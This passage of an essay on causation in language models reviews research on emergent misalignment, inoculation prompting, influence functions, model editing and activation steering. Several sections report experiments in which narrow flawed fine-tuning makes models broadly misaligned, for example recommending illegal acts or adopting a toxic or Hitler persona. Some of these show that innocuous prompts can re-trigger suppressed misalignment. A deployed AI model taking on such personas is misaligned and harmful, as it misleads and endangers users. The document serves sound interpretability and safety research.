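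Later teams used the same design on other subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each. Training on wrong answers in any field produced broad misalignment, and training on correct answers did not. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced the effect in GPT-4.1 with harmless answers that expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Answers that expressed popular tastes had no such effect.

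But datasets can differ in ways nobody intended. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code almost completely reversed the misalignment. Rao and colleagues, in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), also saw very quick recoveries, but traced them largely to the length of the answers in their data. Once they evened out the lengths, their models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Nadaf, in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), argues in reply that the answers that differed in length were ones Rao and colleagues had generated themselves, so the finding does not undermine other teams' datasets.

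The evidence for a difference between insecure and educational code is also weaker than it first seemed. Nadaf trained versions of an open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on each set. Those trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time.

Comparing datasets cannot reveal the effect of anything held fixed, which here includes the starting model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on a test question before the flawed training could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that, in experiments on synthetic data, misalignment spread further between domains when the starting model had learned the task well. The effect of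 the flawed data therefore depends partly on what the model had already learned.

### Naming single training examples

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, look for causes within a dataset. They estimate how a model's behaviour would change if training had given one example slightly more weight:

influence = −(slope of the behaviour) × (curvature of the training loss)⁻¹ × (slope of the loss on the example)

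The loss is the error that training is meant to reduce. Its slope on a training example gives the direction in which that example pushes the weights, and its curvature determines how far they move against the opposing effect of the other examples. The slope of the behaviour with respect to the weights then gives the resulting change in what the model does.

Suppose a model has a single weight w, and training minimises the average of half the squared distance from w to three examples, 1, 2 and 9. The best w is their mean, 4. If the behaviour of interest is w itself, its slope with respect to w is 1, and the curvature of the loss is also 1. The slope of the loss on the third example is 4 − 9 = −5, so that example's influence is 5. Removing it takes away its one-third share of the average loss, which gives a predicted change of −5/3 and a new w of about 2.3. Retraining without the example gives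 1.5. The predicted change has the right sign but is too small, because the method is exact only for very small changes in an example's share of the loss.

Estimates for large networks contain further errors because nobody can compute the full curvature for billions of weights. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports fairly accurate estimates for shallow networks and often wrong ones for deep networks. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues found approximations that worked on language models with up to 52 billion weights, up from a previous limit of about 300 million. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) concluded that influence functions performed poorly in most settings.

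The most convincing check is to remove the examples with the highest scores and train again. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, did this with 5,900 examples of bad career advice and OLMo 3 7B, an open model. Training on all of them gave a misalignment rate of about 45 per cent. They then removed a fifth of the data in different ways, training 12 models each time:

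- removing a random fifth barely changed the rate;
- removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40 per cent;
- removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent.

Removing the examples that a separate classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference. *Concept Influence* (Kowal et al., 2026) also tested influence scores for emergent misalignment by retraining, and likewise found that some bad examples do more damage than others.

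These results are better than the earlier record would suggest, but they show only that the scores can rank examples, not explain them. Paulo and colleagues looked for a property that made an example influential. Clearly wrong and overconfident advice tended to score higher, but choosing examples by such properties worked less well than choosing them by influence. The ranking also depends on the model. When they trained the same model twice with different random seeds, the rankings correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice.

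The data are also highly redundant. A random 5 per cent of the examples produced about as much misalignment as the whole set, so almost no single example was necessary. This resembles an OR gate with thousands of inputs. Influence functions estimate the effect of small changes to one example at a time, and Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not capture how examples interact.

### Confining the change to a few weights

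Fine-tuning acts on a model only by changing its weights, so the weights must be among the causes. The useful question is how small a change is enough. Researchers can find out by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them, called a low-rank adapter. The smallest kind, a rank-1 adapter, consists of two lists of numbers, a and b. If W is a matrix of frozen weights and x is the activation that enters it, then

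output = Wx + (a · x) b

The adapter adds the direction b multiplied by a · x, which measures how strongly the activation x points along a. For a matrix with 5,120 inputs and 5,120 outputs, the adapter has 10,240 numbers, while W has about 26 million.

According to Wang and colleagues, Edward Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix, and reproduced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. Rao and colleagues also induced it with a single adapter. Only the adapter changes in these experiments, so switching it on and off shows that this small change is sufficient to produce the misalignment. It does not show that ordinary fine-tuning would change the model in the same place, since the researchers chose where to put the adapter and froze everything else. It also doesn't explain why such a small change has such broad effects,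 which must depend partly on the frozen weights.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers used one kind of flawed training to identify a sparse set of weights, then pruned them before fine-tuning. Pruning reduced the misalignment that followed, often even when the fine-tuning used a different kind of flawed data, and largely preserved the model's general abilities. Some of the structure relevant to the misalignment was therefore in the weights before the flawed training began.

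### Raising and lowering a direction

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the activations. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o and used it to compare the model before and after fine-tuning.

1. They ran both versions on the same 44 test prompts and recorded the average activation of every feature.
2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most.
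3. They steered the original model by adding each feature's direction to its activations, and steered the misaligned models by subtracting it. They limited the strength so that no more than 10 per cent of the answers became incoherent.
4. They kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly, and read the texts on which each was most active.

The strongest feature was most active on speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activation separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Its activation also rose when only 5 per cent of the training data were bad, before their tests showed any misaligned answers.

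This design keeps the prompts fixed and compares two sets of weights through their activations. It can find a direction that fine-tuning strengthened, but it would miss a direction that matters equally in both versions, a direction the autoencoder did not learn, or a change that appears only in other layers. The comparison also found several mediators with different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors.

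Nadaf tested whether such a direction exists before any flawed training. He had the unmodified Qwen model process the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful. The activations therefore differed only because of the description. From these differences he extracted a small subspace for each of four fields, and the four subspaces overlapped far more than random ones would.

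He then removed the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to 0, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the subspace to the unmodified model at increasing strength raised the rate from 0 to 45.4 per cent. But removing it from a model after its flawed training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. The subspace was therefore necessary for the behaviour to form, but much of the finished behaviour either ran through other parts of the model or survived because this form of removal was weaker.

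The result comes from a single preprint about one model, and it is harder to interpret because the intervention also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was trained on. Nadaf says he cannot tell whether he removed something specific to misalignment or the model's ability to represent a bad character at all.

The same subspace looked unimportant when Nadaf searched for it in the weights. Blocking every weight update along it during training left misalignment at 26.6 per cent, compared with 26.7 per cent without the block. A researcher who had run only this experiment could have dismissed the subspace. However, Nadaf tried only one way of translating it from activations to weights. Another translation might still find a place for it in the weights, so his experiment does not contradict the pruning result.

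### Changing the instruction shown in training

Inoculation prompting does not change the questions and answers in the training data, but adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example of insecure code, then tested the fine-tuned model without it. The model still wrote insecure code but showed very little misalignment elsewhere. The same instruction worked for two other datasets, including the one about odd tastes.

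They also tested whether any added instruction would reduce the behaviour's spread. One that described the specific flaw, saying that the code often contains a subtle error, also worked. A similar instruction that did not mention errors failed, as did a meaningless string.

Tan and colleagues think that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. To test part of this idea, they first trained a Qwen model to answer in Spanish whenever the instruction was "You are Bob". Then they fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capital letters, with "You are Bob" before each one. The instruction limited the spread of Spanish about as well as "You always speak in Spanish" did, although it does not mention the language. A matching instruction for capital letters, "You are Alice", had a weaker effect. In a separate paper, also titled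 *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Nevan Wichers and colleagues report that instructions that elicit a trait more strongly before training tend to suppress it better afterwards.

These experiments keep the answers, the questions and the starting model the same in each comparison, so they can show that the context of an answer matters as well as its content. But a test that never uses an instruction cannot show what the instruction does after training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) also varied the instruction at test time. They inoculated GPT-4.1 with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction and found that even harmless instructions, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", could bring the misalignment back. The same instructions did not cause misalignment in the original model or in a model they had trained on secure code.

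Instructions that mean the opposite of the training instruction can also trigger the behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word in the training instruction, and sentences that negated the instruction still often elicited misaligned answers. In such cases, a prompt's resemblance to the training instruction matters more than its meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) measured resemblance from the text and from the activations it produces, and the activations better predicted which prompts would bring the behaviour back.

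### Four changes to one product

The four answers are compatible, as the formula for the rank-1 adapter shows. On each prompt, the adapter adds the term (a · x) b to the activations, and a researcher can alter this term in four ways. Changing the prompt changes x, and so the size of a · x. Steering the activations against b cancels the term. Deleting the adapter's weights removes it. Different training data would have produced a different a and b.

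Suppose that a · x is 3 on prompts that resemble the training data and 0.1 on all others, so the model misbehaves only on the similar prompts. The data are the distant cause, the weights are the structure that training on the data produced, the direction b is the mediator, and the prompt is the trigger. Experiments on all four would succeed, and the success of one would be no evidence against the others. An inoculation instruction would help determine a during training, and the same words could later raise a · x. In Dretske's terms, it would be a structuring cause during training and a triggering cause afterwards.

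Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weight matrices at once, so a real model has many such products, which may add different directions. This may be why the behaviour can persist after the removal of one mediator. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) penalised a model during fine-tuning for strengthening features linked to misalignment, but its misalignment rate had still reached about 32 per cent after a second pass through the data. Nadaf's stricter method, which removed the subspace completely, still worked after a second pass.

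The teams disagree about why narrow training affects other behaviour. One explanation is that bad answers are evidence about the kind of author the model should imitate, and the model then imitates that author on every topic. Another is that training changes whatever weights help with the narrow task, and some of these happen to affect other behaviour. Nadaf argues for the first, partly because the shared subspace existed before training, but he also found that harmless fine-tuning moved his main measure of misalignment nearly as far as flawed fine-tuning did. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the question open. In both explanations, the data changes the weights, which change the activations, so settling the dispute would not show that any one of the three is the only cause.

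### The cases compared decide the cause

The cause that Waters's test selects from these four depends on which cases are compared, as Dubiński and colleagues' rerun of the original control sets shows. They trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on secure code and another on insecure code for educational purposes. They asked both models the standard test questions, first on their own and then inside a message about preparing materials for a class. The table shows the average share of misaligned answers.

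| Training data | Standard questions | Questions with a classroom message |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | near 0 | near 0 |
| Insecure code for educational purposes | near 0 | 7.1 per cent |

The bottom row compares two kinds of prompt given to one model. The weights and the training data are the same in both cells, so by Waters's test the cause is the prompt and the activations that follow from it. The last column compares two models on the same prompts, so there the cause is the weights and the data. The column for standard questions shows no difference to explain. Betley and colleagues relied on such questions when they reported that the educational set was harmless. The 7.1 per cent depends on both the educational set and the classroom message, so it is almost entirely an interaction, which neither comparison alone would reveal.

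The choice of test prompts can determine whether the training data seem to matter at all. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, less than 0.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned, even when 90 per cent of the data were insecure code. When an instruction asked for the answer as a Python string, a model trained on data with only 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time. The original GPT-4o gave none under that instruction. A researcher who used only the standard questions would have concluded that the insecure code made no difference.

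Comparing more models brings in another cause. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were trained on the same educational data and tested with the same classroom message, but GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.3 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 7.1 per cent of the time. The difference therefore lies in the starting model or in how it responds to training.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three models that researchers had fine-tuned from the same starting model on bad medical, financial and sports advice, respectively. They gave misaligned answers to 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of prompts outside those subjects. The difference in topic explains some of the gap between these rates, but it does not explain why all three models are misaligned when the starting model is not. "Flawed advice" is therefore a more proportional description of the cause of their shared misalignment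 than "flawed medical advice".

Activations depend on both the prompt and the weights, so changing either one changes them. This makes a direction in the activations a candidate cause in nearly every comparison, which may help explain why teams so often report one. It does not make the direction more of a cause than the prompt or the weights, because without steering the direction varies only because one of them does.

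Weights and data usually vary together too, but repeated training runs can separate them. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 ten times on the same data, which included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, with an inoculation instruction about playing unexpected characters. Only the random seed differed between runs. Training with the instruction suppressed the persona in nine of the ten models when they were tested without it. The researchers then gave these nine models the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" and asked their names. Some never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90 per cent of the time. The prompt and training examples were the same for all nine, so by Waters's test the cause of the difference among them is the weights, not the data.

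## Is the component that causes a behaviour the best one to change?

Researchers who have found the part of a network that causes a behaviour will naturally try to change the behaviour there. In the best-known test of this approach, which concerned facts stored in language models, the parts identified as causes were almost unrelated to the parts where changes worked best. Language models allow such a direct test because researchers can locate a behaviour in one experiment and try changing the network in many different places in another. If people single out causes because they are the best places to intervene, as in the account that Woodward examines, the two experiments should usually identify the same part.

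### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where GPT-2 XL stores facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, is denoising with random noise as the corruption. They added noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" in the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", so that the model usually no longer predicted "Seattle". They then restored one activation from the clean run and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned.

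Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the running list at layer 15, at just the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring a layer of neurons recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that neurons in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of its name.

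They then tested the conclusion by changing the weights there. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats a layer's neurons as a lookup table. The neurons' activations at the end of the subject's name form a key k, and the output weights W turn the key into a value Wk, which the layer adds to the running list. To replace that value with a new one, v, ROME computes

u = C⁻¹k / (k · C⁻¹k)

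new weights = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ

Because u · k = 1, the new weights map k to exactly v. The change has the form of a rank-1 adapter, with u as its input direction and v − Wk as its output direction. The matrix C, which records how keys vary in ordinary text, is used to keep the edit's effect on other keys as small as possible.

A toy layer with two neurons and one output shows how editing one fact can change another. Let W = (4, −4), where a positive output favours "Seattle" and a negative one favours "Paris". The Space Needle has the key (1, 0) and gives 4, while the Louvre has the key (0, 1) and gives −4. Suppose we edit the weights to give the Space Needle a new value of −4, which places it in Paris. In the simplest case, C is the identity matrix, so u = (1, 0) and the weights become (−4, −4). The Louvre stays in Paris, but the output for another Seattle landmark with the key (0.5, 0.1) changes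 from 1.6 to −2.4, so the layer now places that landmark in Paris too.

Meng and colleagues scored each edit on the prompt itself, on rewordings of it, and on neighbouring subjects. ROME made GPT-2 XL prefer the new answer on every edited prompt and on 96.4 per cent of the rewordings. The model still preferred the right answer for 75.4 per cent of neighbouring subjects, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer changed the edited prompts just as reliably, but the model then preferred the right answer for only 40.4 per cent of neighbouring subjects.

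"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" applied ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and generalised best around layer 18, close to the site that causal tracing had identified. The paper took this as evidence that it had correctly identified where and how the model stores facts.

### Comparing tracing with editing, fact by fact

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. These averages can agree even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help predict the best layer for editing it. Suppose tracing places one fact at layer 3 and another at layer 9, but edits to both work best at layer 6. The average traced layer and the average best layer to edit are both 6, although tracing placed neither fact there.

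Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore made the comparison separately for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, already knew. The tracing effect was the usual denoising score, the share of the gap between the two runs that restoring a layer closes, here in the probability of the true answer. They scored each edit by the probability of the false answer that it was meant to insert:

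rewrite score = (P new after edit − P new before edit) / (1 − P new before edit)

ROME's default layer in GPT-J is layer 6, where its average rewrite score was 99 per cent. Facts with a larger tracing effect at layer 6 were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in rewrite scores they could predict from each kind of information:

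| Information used | Share of variation predicted |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7 per cent |
| The tracing effect | 1.6 per cent |
| Both | 94.8 per cent |

ROME scored above 96 per cent at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so tracing had little variation left to predict, and the poor last layer probably accounts for much of the 94.7 per cent. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other editing problems, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer predicted 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, which left more to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

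### Did tracing fail, or did it answer another question?

This result may mean that causal tracing does not find where a model stores its facts. Zhang and Nanda found that noise can make factual recall look more concentrated than it is, which is some evidence for this reading. However, Hase and colleagues got similar results when they set representations to zero instead of adding noise, used a second set of facts, or repeated the comparison in GPT-2 XL.

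One interpretation is that tracing shows which activations carry a fact in an ordinary run, while editing depends on where a change can best override the fact. Suppose that layer 5 adds 4 to the logit of "Seattle" relative to "Paris" and layer 9 adds nothing. An edit that makes layer 9 subtract 10 changes the relative logit from 4 to −6, although layer 9 had no part in the original answer. Tracing would correctly identify layer 5 as a cause of that answer, but layer 9 would still be a reasonable place to edit.

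Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact. If so, there is no special reason to edit the layer that holds a fact rather than another middle layer. Hase and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis but find it surprising, because a transformer's later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones.

If the two experiments differ only in the question they answer, making the questions more alike should make the results agree more closely. Hase and colleagues tried this with a task they call fact forcing, in which the edit must make the model give the true answer even when noise is added to the subject, as in tracing. The tracing and editing results were related this time, but tracing added only about 3 percentage points. The second reading explains why tracing need not guide editing, but not why the link remains weak when the two tasks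 nearly match.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, adapted methods for aligning whole models to find the best possible edit at a given location. The best edits at random locations could work as well as aligning the full model, so a successful edit is little or no evidence that the behaviour resides where the edit was made. This weakens a common form of validation, described by Sawant and Krejčí (2026) in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, in which researchers decompose a network, guess what the parts do and check the guess, for example by intervening. If a random part would also pass the check, passing it is little evidence about the chosen part.

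Later editing methods still benefit from choosing their location carefully. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons and reports better editing success and less damage to unrelated facts than other locate-then-edit methods, though with somewhat lower fluency. It also reports that editors guided by causal tracing did poorly on similar but unrelated facts. *ManiEdit* (2026) studies a series of edits that insert longer passages of text. Adding its localisation step to an existing editor, EvoEdit, raised the overlap between the model's answers and the target text in all six combinations of model and benchmark, in one case from 16.1 to 28.9 on a scale of 0 to 100. Within ManiEdit itself, the step added 3.8 points on average.

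These gains do not contradict Hase and colleagues, who also found that the location of an edit matters a great deal, but that causal tracing was a poor way to choose it. A localisation step can be useful in an editor if it finds where edits work well, whether or not the model normally stores the fact there.

Removing knowledge is harder than replacing an answer. An editor can insert "Paris" with one strong enough change, but to remove "Seattle" it has to deal with every route that supplies the answer, and networks often have several. Even so, tracing helped no more with erasure than with replacement in Hase and colleagues' tests. They measured how far the probability of the true answer fell on given wordings, so the model might still have been able to produce the fact some other way. Meng and colleagues found that changing "The Space Needle is in Seattle" does not change how the model completes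 a sentence that starts from Seattle and asks for its landmark, so changing both takes two edits.

### Steering against simpler methods

The same question arises for steering. To make a model write more positively, for example, researchers can average its activations over positive texts, subtract the average over negative texts, and add a multiple of the difference to its activations as it writes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats a consistent effect on the behaviour as evidence that the representation causally influences it. Whether the representation is a good thing to change depends on what else researchers could change.

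*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with those alternatives on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two sizes of Gemma 2. Each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A second language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and an answer with any 0 gets 0. This penalises a method that forces the Golden Gate Bridge into a reply that doesn't answer the question.

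They also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter | not tested | 0.615 |
| One direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
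| Autoencoder feature with a matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Simply asking the model to mention the concept worked best. The table also shows that how well a method detects a concept has little to do with how well it steers the model. The linear classifier was among the best detectors but one of the worst at steering, and choosing autoencoder features for detection made them much better detectors but no better for steering.

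A small example shows how this can happen. Let c be how positive a text is and z how formal it is, and suppose that two neurons compute

n1 := c + z

n2 := z

The difference n1 − n2 always equals c, so the direction (1, −1) is a perfect detector of positive text. But making the text more positive changes only n1. Adding (1, −1) to the activations raises n1 by 1 and lowers n2 by 1, which makes the text 2 units more positive and 1 unit less formal. Adding (1, 0) instead makes the text more positive without changing its formality.

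Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated autoencoders because many of the features had poor labels. They labelled features in the larger Gemma model with the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and chose a steering strength for each feature. For several of the forums they used, the features then steered about as well as AxBench's low-rank adapter, though still not as well as prompting. The comparison is imperfect because the adapter's score comes from AxBench's own concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels, so part of the improvement probably comes from easier concepts.

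Jørgensen and Hansen also tried leaving out the step that checks whether a feature affects the output. This made steering only slightly worse, which surprised them because a feature that tracks a topic doesn't necessarily cause the model to write about it. They still describe steering with features as "controlled" damage to the model, more useful for checking what a feature means than for use in a product.

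### Steering that works on average

Steering can also work on average but backfire on some inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) therefore reports both the average change in the logit difference and the share of inputs on which it changes in the wrong direction. Suppose that steering towards positive sentiment changes the logit difference on five prompts by 3, 2.5, 2, −0.5 and −1. The average change is 1.2, but steering made the model less positive on two of the five prompts.

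Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that for some concepts, irrelevant biases contributed much of steering's effect on a given input. How well steering worked depended more on the dataset than on the model, and for several concepts a reasonable change to the prompt was enough to stop it working well. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely and was often reversed on individual inputs. Steering worked better when the differences between positive and negative examples pointed in a similar direction, which suggests that some behaviours have no single direction to steer along.

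According to *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026), some vectors chosen for steering may push the model away from the concept they were meant to promote. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found in language models could be one reason. These are units whose activity rises with a signal while their output opposes it. A researcher looking for units that track the signal would find them, and strengthening them would push the model the wrong way.

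### A lever the model may not use

Even when steering works on every input, it may not act through the mechanism the model normally uses. In the toy model of agreement, setting S to 5 controls the verb, although no noun ever sets S to 5. In Makelov and colleagues' example, the misleading diagonal controls the output through a unit that is always 0 in ordinary runs.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests this in a model that must track a changing state. Earlier experiments had identified a "register", the part of the activations from which the model reads the current state. Writing a new state directly into the register produced the intended next state 80 per cent of the time. Steering with a function vector, a direction that stands for a whole task, did so on 64.3 per cent of new examples. The steering vector also changed the activations 2.19 times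 as much as the matching change to the register, a difference that the outputs alone don't show. Steering clearly did not write to the register directly, but it may not have bypassed the register, because later layers might turn the larger change into the right register value.

The size of a change matters because a large one can take the activations outside their usual range. Suppose a model represents the months as points on a circle, with January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1) and July at (−1, 0). Steering in a straight line from January to July passes through (0, 0), which is not a month, while steering around the circle passes through April. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares steering in a straight line with steering along the curve. It also runs the test in reverse, by searching for interventions that produce natural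 outputs and checking whether the activations stay on the curve.

Researchers who claim that a model normally uses a direction need evidence beyond successful steering. For sentiment, they could check that the activation along the direction differs between positive and negative reviews in the unmodified model, and that replacing its value on a positive review with one from a negative review changes the output. They could also check whether steering within the range seen on real reviews is enough to change the output. A direction that fails all three checks may still work well for steering.

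### Judging methods by what they are good for

Some researchers see little reason to ask whether a model normally uses a component if changing that component gives the result they want. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing problems that matter for the safe development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, and measuring progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal and give quick feedback. It also recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting, steering and reading a model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when these fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presents the change as a way for his team to address safety problems in today's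 models.

Results on editing and steering support much of this. Trying every layer was a better guide to where to edit a fact than tracing was. AxBench's results would have been less disappointing if more researchers had first compared their methods with prompting.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* calls pragmatic interpretability "quietly broken" because it judges interpretability tools by whether they improve a chosen downstream metric. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the change of direction but warns of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people optimise for it. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that nobody could have said in advance how the most important breakthroughs would matter, citing Newton and Darwin.

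Joshi and colleagues object that a method's success on a test does not show where it will stop working. They point out that researchers in causal inference call this problem transportability and have methods for stating the conditions under which a result carries over. One of their examples is data in which sentiment and topic always change together.

Suppose a model has two activations, the first for sentiment (1 for positive, −1 for negative) and the second for topic (1 for films, −1 for restaurants). Suppose also that all the positive reviews in the data are about films and all the negative ones are about restaurants. Positive reviews then have the activations (1, 1) and negative ones (−1, −1), so the difference between the averages is (2, 2). Steering a negative restaurant review by adding this difference gives (1, 1), and the model writes something positive about a film. This scores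 perfectly if the proxy task only counts positive words, even though the topic has changed. Someone who knew that the direction represents topic as well as sentiment would predict this failure.

A pragmatist can reply that a better proxy task would also check that the model is still talking about restaurants. That is true, but somebody has to think of that check, and a causal account helps by suggesting which checks to run. Even without a causal account, though, a wide range of tests can justify expecting a fix to carry over. The case for causal understanding is stronger for situations that nobody can test beforehand, such as inputs that don't exist yet.

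### One behaviour and four aims

The choice of what to study or change depends on the aim. Suppose that a shop uses a language model to summarise customer reviews, and that a three-star review comes out sounding like five stars. The developer fine-tuned the model on summaries from a marketing department, and the shop's instruction asks for a friendly tone. Let M be 1 if the training used the marketing summaries, F be 1 if the instruction asks for friendliness, and P be a signal for praise in the activations:

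P := 2 × M × F

summary rating := review rating + P

Both M and F are 1, so P is 2 and the summary sounds like five stars.

To explain this summary, a researcher needs to know what it depended on in this run, and through which steps. Cause here means counterfactual dependence along a route the model actually used, and the proposed route runs from the friendly instruction through P to the wording. The researcher can test this by setting P to 0, its value in a run with a neutral instruction. If the summary still sounds like a five-star review and no backup has taken over, the route did not go through P.

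To predict how the model will respond to other reviews and other instructions, a researcher needs a relationship that holds when circumstances change. That means knowing what turns P on, which might include words like "polite" as well as "friendly", in addition to knowing that P raises the rating. Mueller wants circuits to keep some purely local causes for this purpose, but thinks the components that directly affect the output may be enough for editing or pruning. The researcher should write down predictions for new products and new instructions before testing them. Wrong predictions would count against the account, even if P works well for steering.

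For repair, the cause that matters is the lever, and the best target is the one that corrects the summaries most reliably with the least damage. The shop could start by deleting the word "friendly", which takes almost no effort. If the shop wants to keep the friendly tone, the developer could train the model on faithful summaries or steer against P. It would count against a repair if it failed on new reviews, made some summaries less accurate, or did no better than a simpler change. A steering direction could be a good repair even if the model doesn't normally use it.

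Assigning responsibility requires a cause among people's decisions. P would be 0 if either M or F were 0, so the summary depended on both the choice of training data and the wording of the instruction. Hart and Honoré's account suggests that we usually single out the cause that departs from what is normal or expected. Asking for a friendly tone is ordinary, so if the developer had promised faithful summaries, the natural target is the choice of marketing material. One test is to train a copy of the model on faithful summaries and keep the friendly instruction. If its summaries are still inflated, the marketing material was not to blame. Even if they become accurate, the shop may share responsibility for reasons that no experiment on the model would reveal, such as a warning from the developer that friendly instructions inflate ratings.
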